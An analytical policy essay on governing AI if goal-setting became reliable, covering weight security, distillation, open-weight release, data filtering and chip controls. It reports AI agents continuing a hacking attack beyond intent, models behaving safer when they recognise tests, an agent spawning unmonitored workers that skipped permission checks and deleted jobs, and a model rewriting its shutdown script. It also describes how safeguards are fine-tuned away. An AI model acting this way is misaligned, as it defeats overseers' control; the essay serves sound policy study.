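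The formula also counts every catastrophe equally. An accident with an AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, while a successful attack might kill a million people. With the invented numbers, if an accident were about 25 times as bad as an attack, the two risks would still be equally serious at *r* = 0.99. Someone who believes that accidents threaten human extinction and misuse mostly does not could accept the arithmetic and still put alignment first.

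The parties are also not independent of each other. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which several people or governments each control an obedient AI that can improve itself. Whoever strikes first probably wins, so each has a reason to strike before the others do. If so, the danger grows faster than the number of parties, and removing even a well-meaning one reduces the danger more than the formula implies. The post concludes that the world might survive a handful of such systems, though not indefinitely. One commenter doubts that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology, and another argues that having more parties would better deter an aggressor, since the others could unite against it. The value of keeping the number of parties low depends heavily on whether attackers have this advantage, and the post offers little evidence that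 they do.

Even perfectly obedient systems can do harm together. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment doesn't carry over from single systems to groups, or from groups to a society that includes people and institutions. He cites a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several AI agents recognised that the attack went beyond what people had intended, but carried on. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Those agents were not reliable in the sense used here, but Großmann's broader point would still apply to reliable ones, because competition between systems can cause damage that none of their controllers wanted, and the formula does not account for such damage.

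### The measures one by one

The table shows how the value of doing more of each measure would likely change if goal-setting became reliable. It covers only the risk of catastrophe and assumes that *ms* < *a* < *s*, as in the example.

| Measure | Change in value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Falls | It has already prevented most of the accidents it could prevent |
| Tests for unintended goals | Falls, but more slowly | People still need evidence that control is as reliable as it seems |
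| Weight security | Rises | A thief could make the stolen system obey |
| Limits on open release | Rises for the most dangerous models | Malicious people can download and retrain a published model along with everyone else |
| Chip controls | Falls as a blanket limit, rises if aimed at malicious parties | Excluding well-meaning parties prevents fewer accidents |
| Checks on compute renters | Rises | They can single out people who might train or retrain a dangerous system |
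| Checks on model users | Falls if the developer controls the model reliably | The model itself refuses more of the harmful requests |
| Resilience | Rises | It makes attacks less likely to succeed, whoever is behind them |
| Checks on authorised holders | Rises | An obedient system won't hinder an owner with bad intentions |

Alignment research loses value in this scenario because it has succeeded, so cutting it before then would be a mistake. If developers stopped at *r* = 0.5, most of the catastrophes in the example would still be accidents. Although Ball and Hackemann warn about censorship, they call secure alignment critical for AI that could carry out many far-reaching tasks by itself.

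Tests keep more of their value because nobody can observe *r* directly. Großmann cites proofs that no finite set of observations can generally certify how a system will behave across an unlimited range of inputs. He also describes an experiment in which models refused more harmful requests on safety tests after being fine-tuned on texts about how evaluations work. This suggests that a model can look safer than it is when it recognises a test. A government that shifted its budget because of a misleading test would give up protection against accidents that it still needed.

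Weight security and chip controls both reduce the number of parties with powerful models, but they keep out different people. Someone who steals a powerful model is much more likely to be malicious than a party picked at random, so weight security disproportionately keeps out malicious people without anyone having to judge their intentions. A limit on chips for a whole country also keeps out its hospitals and universities. Guest and colleagues expect keeping malicious people away from other people's models to matter more than stopping them from building their own, which costs far more. The stronger case for chip controls may be that they also slow careless developers, but this reason weakens as *r* rises.

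Resilience works even when exclusion fails. According to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), AI abilities spread beyond the largest developers in ways that are harder for regulators to see and police. A government can't exclude a malicious party it can't find, but vaccines and secure computers would still lower *s*. Resilience also helps against authorised holders, whom access control by definition does not keep out.

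Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures, one of which shows why those holders need separate attention. In it, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because few others would get the technology, but rate the risks of war, a lasting bad regime, and loss of control as high. Reliable goal-setting would remove much of the risk of losing control but leave the risks of war and a lasting bad regime. Similarly, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that countries would still need to address misuse and concentrated power even if someone solved alignment quickly.

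Some measures are worth having whether or not goal-setting becomes reliable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that governance measures such as know-your-customer rules, independent risk assessments and clearer liability can reduce either misuse or takeover by misaligned AI without making the other more likely. That makes them a safer choice than most for a government that doesn't know *r*.

### People who ask and people who retrain

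Identity checks on customers would probably become more important for companies that rent out compute and less important for companies that offer access to a model. A renter with a copy of the weights can change what the model is willing to do, while a model user can only ask it for help.

Suppose that 1,000 malicious customers use a well-meaning developer's model, and that each would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if the model never refused. The developer wants the model to refuse, so these customers can succeed only when the developer's control fails, which has probability 1 − *r*. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.1 × (1 − *r*), which is 0.05 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.001 at *r* = 0.99. Misuse by customers therefore falls as control becomes more reliable, as accidents do. At *r* = 0.99, a check that caught half of these customers would prevent only 0.0005 expected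 catastrophes. A check with an even chance of catching one malicious party who can retrain a model would prevent 0.03 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.05 at *r* = 0.99.

Customers who can fine-tune a model without holding its weights fall between these cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare them to the model's designers, since they can adapt its behaviour and goals to their own preferences. Guest and colleagues note that developers who control the weights can still enforce some safeguards on this fine-tuning. It would make sense to vet these customers more like renters of compute than like people who only ask the model questions, especially if the developer can't inspect what they have taught it.

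Ordinary users would still need some checks, because an obedient model may lack information about whom it is helping. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may send the same request. Großmann describes a drug company asking an AI system to improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless unless a dangerous pathogen relies on a closely related interaction, and it may be that nobody knows this at the time. He also cites a proof that some harmful requests can be indistinguishable from harmless ones to any efficient filter. A developer could refuse all such requests, but that would shut out the vaccine researcher too. If it checked identities, it could offer the riskiest kinds of help to people with a known laboratory and a good reason to ask, and let everyone else use the model for other tasks without a check.

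## Could the weights of powerful models be protected from theft?

Developers could probably protect their models' weights from most criminals, but they cannot yet protect them from a capable government that badly wants a copy. The refusals and identity checks that limit customers work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards and run it in private, where the developer cannot see the requests or cut off the service.

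A stolen model would be worth more to a thief if goal-setting were reliable. Removing the safeguards stops the model from refusing, but the thief also needs it to pursue a new goal dependably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 50 steps and fails if the model departs from its instructions at any of them. A model with a 95 per cent chance of following its instructions at each step would get through all 50 about 8 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance at each step, it would do so about 95 per cent of the time.

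The thief would also need to know how to set the model's goals. Anyone can use a published method, and a secret one may be harder to guard than the weights. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study by the US research organisation RAND, such know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

### RAND's five security levels

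The usual benchmark for weight security comes from an earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND (2024) focused on weights because they contain most of what makes a powerful model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models at the time, and arguably two, had already leaked irretrievably.

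The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They then defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Access logs, regular software updates, logins that need more than a password |
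| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, constant monitoring |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
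| 5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 routes of attack in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as using a stolen password or exploiting outdated software. An attacker might also bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up signals that leak from a computer. The most extreme route is a military takeover of the building. Because an attacker needs only one route to work, a developer with otherwise excellent defences can still lose the weights if somebody has left a second copy on a less secure machine.

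The size of the weights helps the defender, because the largest models take up terabytes and that much data takes time to send out. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy one terabyte in under three hours. If the developer limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take nearly four months, and the security team would have much longer to notice. Level 4 requires hardware to enforce such limits, because an intruder who has taken over a computer can change its software. But a popular model also has to send many answers to its customers, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether these limits work and how much they would interfere with legitimate use.

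Level 4 also calls for confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model runs. At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Even approved staff cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable supplier. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

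The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the highest levels than the lowest. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A developer that met every level 5 requirement would therefore not know how safe its weights were from such an operation.

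### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited security reviews and two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", meaning level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought that what the companies spend on security does not match what they say about risk, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

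Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. An outside assessor could miss defences or weaknesses, so either company could be slightly above or slightly below level 3. Anthropic much more clearly falls short of level 4, because it concedes the main point in its own risk report of August 2026.

Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the full report. It calls these protections ASL-3, a name from its own scale, which is different from RAND's. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several "zero-days" (software flaws still unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic says no leading developer can stop such attackers.

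Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, and hourly identity checks for the most privileged accounts. It blacks out caveats about six of the ten in the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well any one of them works. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company probably falls short of its own ASL-3 standard, quoting a policy that counts terrorist organisations and ordinary employees among the attackers ASL-3 should stop.

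Practice elsewhere may be worse. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's level 2 already rules out.

### The price of isolation

Better security would slow research. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that the companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. A researcher who can now try an idea on a model in a few minutes might have to wait for colleagues to approve the experiment.

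RAND's experts disagreed most about security measures that would make researchers less productive. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests letting researchers work with the model through software that runs their experiments but never lets them copy the weights. This would reduce the conflict between security and productivity, although someone would have to build the software and keep it secure.

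The delay hurts the developer, while much of the benefit goes to people a thief might have harmed. A company that isolated its systems before its rivals did could also fall behind them. Both problems support Neuberger's view that governments should require better security, since a rule would slow all the leading companies in a country at once, though not their foreign competitors.

There is also disagreement about which attackers to plan for. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that defending weights against a superpower is implausible, and that security should aim to keep them from terrorists. This fits their wider plan, in which the great powers deter each other and cooperate to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. Keeping weights from terrorists corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. If Rosen is right, the leading companies have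 not fully reached even this more modest target.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, proposes aiming higher, with a national effort to reach RAND's top level. Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help adversaries with fewer resources. A criminal group might then manage attacks that only a state can carry out today, and level 3 would no longer stop it. A state could also steal a model and store it badly, making it easier for terrorists to steal.

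RAND expects some of the top measures to take years, partly because they involve rethinking how companies build data centres, so a developer that waits until its model is dangerous enough to justify level 5 will start too late. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already sets out requirements for AI data centres and is designed to limit the loss of productivity.

There are also useful levels of security between those that stop only terrorists and those that stop superpowers. Level 4 would stop most standard operations by state hackers, though a top-priority operation might still get through. A government can run only a few top-priority operations at a time, so it would have to give up other targets to steal the model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may well be right that no developer can rule out theft by a superpower, but making it rare and difficult would still be useful.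 A sensible plan would be to reach level 3 now, require level 4 for the most dangerous models, and start early on the hardware that level 5 needs.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It doesn't require stealing weights, but RAND includes it among its 38 routes of attack. Isolated storage and hardware limits do little to prevent it, because attackers can get the answers through the service that the developer sells.

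The US government now treats distillation as a security problem. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI said China-based AI companies were using it against leading American models. These agencies have an interest in protecting American companies, but Anthropic's risk report also describes distillation of its models. Anthropic defines a "distillation attack" as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train another model (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The attackers get around controls such as the company's ban on customers in certain regions.

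*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes a model trained on them better at high-risk work in coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic's main defence is to hide how its model reaches an answer. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens many of the comments that the main model writes between actions. When Anthropic trained other models on transcripts with and without these defences, the defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them.

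Hiding a model's reasoning also has a drawback for safety, because honest customers who see only a summary have a harder time checking what the model is doing. If goal-setting were reliable, customers would have less need to check, and developers could hide more of the reasoning with less harm to safety.

Distillation certainly copies a model's abilities to some extent, or companies would have no reason to do it. It can also copy tendencies. thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a bug that led the company to train one of its own models on examples of bad behaviour that the model was only supposed to report. The model became more prone to flattery and less reliably harmless. It was also about twice as likely as an earlier model, at a comparable point in training, to continue a harmful answer that someone had started for it. Anthropic then restarted the training from before the error.

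This accident happened inside one company and involved bad behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about distillation. It does suggest that a model trained on another's transcripts can pick up habits along with skills. But the model could pick up a habit without the goal behind it. It might refuse in situations like those in the transcripts and behave quite differently elsewhere, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

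Someone who copies a model by training on its transcripts chooses which transcripts to use, so they can leave out every refusal if they want a compliant model. thezvi describes the danger as a copy that has the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If goal-setting were reliable, the copier could also give the new model different goals. A developer therefore shouldn't expect its model's good behaviour to protect anyone from a distilled copy.

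Distillation is still less useful to a copier than stealing the weights. The copier must already have a fairly capable model to train, and that model usually gains only some of the original's abilities. So distillation probably helps rival companies and states more than it helps a small violent group.

### Criminals, insiders and governments

Protection against outside criminals looks attainable. Most of the level 3 measures use known techniques, and the experts RAND consulted differed only about the details. But a system that stops nearly every attack may eventually fail. If each serious attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A single success would defeat the protection, since nobody can recall stolen copies.

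Insiders are harder to stop, because some people need access to do their jobs. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models that were not part of their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models. Anthropic closed the route the same day it learned of it, and nobody took any weights. The separation between using a model and copying it worked, but the company's own monitoring did not catch the contractors. thezvi considers distillation the main danger from such access.

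AI agents are becoming insiders too. In another incident in the August report, an employee at Anthropic gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and that nobody was monitoring. One of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake, and this was discovered only because of the damage. Reliable goal-setting would help, since agents that pursued only the company's goals would not try to copy the weights for their own purposes. But an agent could still take its goals from a dishonest employee, so the company would also need to limit what any one person could order an agent to do.

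No developer can currently count on stopping a capable government from stealing its weights, and Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. As AI companies rent more data centres, they have more sites to defend, some less secure than others. AI is also improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. When a developer checks its customers more carefully or makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

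The realistic aim against governments, for now, is delay. The most capable models go out of date quickly, so a state that needs an extra year to steal one may get little that it couldn't have built or bought by then. Delay would do less good if the model could already help kill millions of people, because the model would be just as dangerous when it was stolen a year later.

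## Should the strongest models still be released for download?

If goal-setting became reliable, developers could still publish most of their models, but they would have good reason to hold back the few that could help someone kill large numbers of people. An open-weight release gives everyone the file that a thief would otherwise have to steal, so better security can't protect a model once its developer publishes it. Holding a model back also keeps it from the people who would have downloaded it, most of whom mean no harm.

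### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not do the same with that model, because downloaded copies keep working even after a developer stops offering them.

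A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse, check who its customers are and close the accounts of people who break its rules. It can put filters around the model to block dangerous requests and answers. None of this works on a downloaded copy. The developer may publish its filters along with the weights, but users can leave them out. Researchers can't reliably tell how many copies exist or what people do with them.

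People who download a model can also retrain it. A business might do this to adapt the model to its own documents, but Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How easily safeguards come off

Since Guest and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model's safety training could be largely removed for a few hundred dollars, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, mostly without success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the model's weights after a batch of examples.

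Some safeguards fail even when nobody is attacking them. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles a model's internal activity whenever a dangerous topic comes up. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that retrained such a model on its own files could remove the safeguard without noticing.

A likely reason is that safety fine-tuning hides an ability without removing it. The model still has the knowledge from pretraining, and a little more training restores the ability. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make the safeguards harder to undo.

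### Goals that last until the next holder

Better goal-setting would make this problem worse. If a developer publishes a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons, someone could download it and use the same goal-setting methods to remove the refusal and set a different goal. That person, like the thief of a private model, would then have a system that pursues the new goal as dependably as it pursued the old one.

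Once methods for reliably setting an AI's goals became known, people could also apply them to any suitable model they had already downloaded, including models published when nobody could steer them well. So a developer deciding whether to publish a model today has to consider what people will be able to do with it after several more years of alignment research.

A developer might instead try to lock a model's goals so that no later holder could change them. Nobody knows how to do this against someone who can alter every number in the model. A lock would also stop honest holders from correcting a mistake in the original goals.

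### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Since refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers try to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed biology texts that could be useful for weapons from the training data, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words).

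A simple program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and approved any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90 per cent of documents passed. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded the rest. In the milder version, they used a small language model to pick out harmless documents among the flagged documents from the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

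The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their scores in other subjects did not measurably drop. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

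That is still not much protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing power to undo the filter would cost less than $100. The attacker would also need suitable texts, which may cost more. The collection used in the experiment and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a similar collection. This could stop a lone attacker with little money or expertise, but not a government.

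An attacker can also supply the missing information with each question, without retraining the model. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring if the model is a reliable agent that can search, read and plan for someone who lacks the skill.

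Later studies have improved on the method, mostly using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with one-thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. These figures don't measure how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers a worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it.

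In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, took one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion weights then needed 20 times as much medical training to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. In their smallest model the factor was only three, so the method seems to work better as models grow. But 20 times as much was still only about two million tokens, or roughly the text of 15 long novels.

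The results are worse for specialised biological models, which developers usually publish. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger models became noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored this ability and cost about $80 in computing power, even for the largest model.

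All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the methods would work as well at full scale. Casper and colleagues mention that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They also doubt that filtering can separate closely intertwined abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

Filtering also doesn't control a model's goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of the training texts, but not from acquiring tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Anyone who downloads a filtered model can give it new goals. With reliable goal-setting methods, they would have an obedient assistant that knows little about viruses but could still help with fraud, surveillance or a coup.

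A related technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer could then serve the complete model to vetted customers and publish the version without that part. Maiwald and colleagues count this as an advantage over filtering, which produces only a model without the knowledge. Publishing the reduced version would let a university download a strong general model without giving strangers help with pathogens, provided that restoring the knowledge was difficult enough.

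### The case for openness

The argument over open weights became political in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. The release prompted an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google and Meta. OpenAI joined after the first signatories, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*.

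The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying top prices for every task. More companies can then compete, and customers don't become dependent on one supplier. Customers can also keep their data private. A hospital, for example, could run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company.

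The letter also argues that openness improves safety. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, agree that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Some supporters also see openness as protection against concentrated power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said so when he endorsed the letter, as 吕 (2026) reports in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*. Reliable goal-setting would strengthen this argument, since an obedient system would give a great deal of power to a company or government that alone possessed it.

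Both sides have money at stake, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. 吕 points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares whose value depends on customers paying for a closed model.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

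Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories, thinking of computer security, argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find and fix the same weaknesses. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He would settle the question by testing models before release.

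Amodei's distinction seems right. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, so publishing a model that finds software flaws could leave most people safer after a short, dangerous period. Nothing comparable exists for a new disease. The letter's point about outside inspection also has a limit, since a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a published model can warn people but can't fix the copies they have already downloaded.

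Most of the benefits of releasing models for download don't require releasing the strongest ones. A hospital can keep its records private with a year-old downloadable model, and a developer can let selected researchers study a model's internals without publishing it. Concentrated power is harder to address in these ways, because a weak open model does little to balance a strong closed one.

### What would one more release add?

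Defenders of openness often propose judging a release by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it would add to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. If a downloadable model already gives an attacker the same help, withholding a second one deprives honest users without protecting anyone. The test rightly rules out objections to a model that only repeats information found in any library.

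Regulators who compare each release only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each release makes an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous one did, and that regulators consider a 10 per cent increase acceptable. After ten releases, all of which passed the test, an attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

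The risk that a release adds also depends on which existing models it is compared with. A closed model may have the same abilities as the one awaiting release, but attackers who use it face filters and may lose their accounts, so publishing an equally capable model would still add risk. If goal-setting improved, tests that compared only what models know would miss some differences in risk. Two models with identical biology scores could add very different amounts of risk, because an attacker could do more with the one that was easier to steer.

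### DeepSeek's three tiers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has adopted a version of this test as company policy. On 3 December 2026, it published a summary of how it will decide which models to release. It will keep publishing weights, but a model it approves for use through its own servers will need separate approval for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports.

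DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It assigns the model one of three tiers for each area, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still count as dangerous in biology.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
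| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model comes to a "red line", measures to reduce the risk, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing that the remaining risk is below the red line by a documented safety margin |

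If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The company also records a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to each risk, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Tracking the cumulative contribution could help prevent small increases in risk from adding up, if the company is willing to act on what it finds.

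The bottom tier has the same weakness as the marginal-risk test. Whenever any company publishes a stronger model, the standard for L1 rises, and DeepSeek can publish more capable models under its easiest rules. The top tier doesn't depend on competitors in this way, because the red line is supposed to mark a fixed level of danger. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own departments, including its product team, although it may invite outside experts, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

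Testing without filters is a clear improvement, because that is how many people will run the model. Shortly before the policy was published, the research organisation Concordia AI tested one of DeepSeek's models. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. But an attacker can also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues call for tests in which evaluators tamper with a model before release, which would better show what a malicious holder could do with it.

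Other Chinese developers have disclosed less specifically about open weights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a general framework, written with Concordia AI, for managing the risks of advanced AI. DeepSeek refers to its red lines, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as the first in China designed specifically for open-weight release.

### Stages, delays and bans

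The mildest restriction is staged release, in which a developer first offers partial access, watches what people do and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The developer could let early customers fine-tune the model on its own servers, to learn how retraining changes the model while access can still be withdrawn. This restricts honest users little. But a patient attacker would behave well until the weights were published, and the developer could not take them back after that. Staged release is therefore better at revealing unexpected faults than at stopping people who already plan to misuse the model.

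Delaying release by a year or two would give society time to prepare. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer could first give it to the companies that maintain the software, then publish it after they had fixed the flaws. A delay would protect much less against biological attacks, unless governments used the time to build up vaccines and other defences. Its value also depends on how far open models trail closed ones, because a delay achieves nothing once somebody else has published an equivalent model.

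Banning the release of models above a capability threshold would offer the most protection but have the greatest drawbacks. To be useful, the threshold would have to be based on specific dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with a pandemic weapon, rather than on general intelligence or model size. Regulators would have to test retrained versions as well as the original. Otherwise, developers could pass by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, even though anyone who downloads it can remove that training. A national ban would stop only that nation's developers. Amodei thinks that even mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

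If goal-setting were reliable, it would probably work best for developers to stage the release of every strong model, delay those that mainly endanger software, and withhold those that could give an ordinary group serious help with a biological weapon. They could still publish versions of the withheld models without the dangerous knowledge. Developers should publish the full versions only if the same help was already available elsewhere, or if researchers developed a safeguard that cost far more to remove than the present $80 or $100.

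## Could controls on chips and checks on customers keep malicious actors out?

Controls on chips and checks on customers could stop most malicious groups from building their own powerful AI model and limit what a thief does with a stolen one. They would do much less to stop a small group from retraining a model it has already downloaded, because retraining takes little computing power. Developers who keep their strongest weights private would still need both kinds of control, because someone dangerous could otherwise buy the chips to train an equally capable model, or sign up as a customer and ask the private model for help.

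### Why governments can control chips

Chips are easier to control than model weights or training methods, which anyone who has them can easily copy. Each chip has a serial number and has to be manufactured and shipped, and the buyer can't make another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that few companies can produce the chips that run leading models, and that most of these chips are in large data centres. A government can therefore start with a handful of manufacturers instead of everyone who might want to misuse AI.

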